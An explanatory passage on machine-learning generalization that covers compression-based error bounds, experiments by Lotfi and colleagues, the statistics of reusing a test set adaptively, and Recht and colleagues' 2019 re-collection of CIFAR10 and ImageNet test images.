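A capacity bound can help explain a network's error because it relates the error to a property of the learned rule that can be examined. Lotfi and colleagues compared a network that shares weights across the image, like LeCun's, with a fully connected one of the same size, about 500,000 parameters. On real photographs, the network with shared weights could be described in fewer bits for the same training error, and its error bounds were lower. This advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pixels. When they shuffled the labels, all the bounds were 100 per cent. Similarly, a network with built-in rotational symmetry compressed better on rotated digits but not on upright ones. A test set would show the same differences in error,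 but not their link to description length.

In a related 2024 experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and on random sequences, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner than the patterned ones.

The bounds are also useful when labelled examples are scarce, because the learner can use every example for both training and the guarantee. If she sets aside 20 of 100 examples for testing, she loses a fifth of her training data, and the margin of error on the test is still 30 percentage points. Sterkenburg notes that when data are plentiful, an engineer choosing among several classes may do better with held-out examples than with the penalties of structural risk minimisation.

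### Using the test set again

The margin of 1.4 points holds for one network, tested once. If an engineer fixes 100 networks in advance and picks the best, the margin is 2.0 points. Usually, though, she designs each network after seeing how the previous ones did. If she learns only whether each new network beats the best so far, she has 100 yes-or-no answers after 100 tests, and different answers would have led her to different networks. Her class contains every network she might have reached, about 2^100 of them, and the margin is 6.0 points.

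This can do damage even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples with yes-or-no labels, and someone submits 1,000 rules that each answer by coin toss. About half score above 50 per cent by luck. The submitter reverses the answers of the others, so that every rule does slightly better than chance on the test set, and then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The vote gets about 60 per cent of the test set right, but on new examples it is still no better than a coin toss. This gap of about 10 points is within the theory's margin of about 19 points for a rule built from 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

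Researchers had been using the CIFAR10 and ImageNet test sets for years when Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked in 2019 whether repeated testing had inflated the reported accuracy. They collected new test photographs, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the networks that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too, and by wider margins. If repeated testing had caused the drop, the latest networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, so the old and new test sets did not come from quite the same source.
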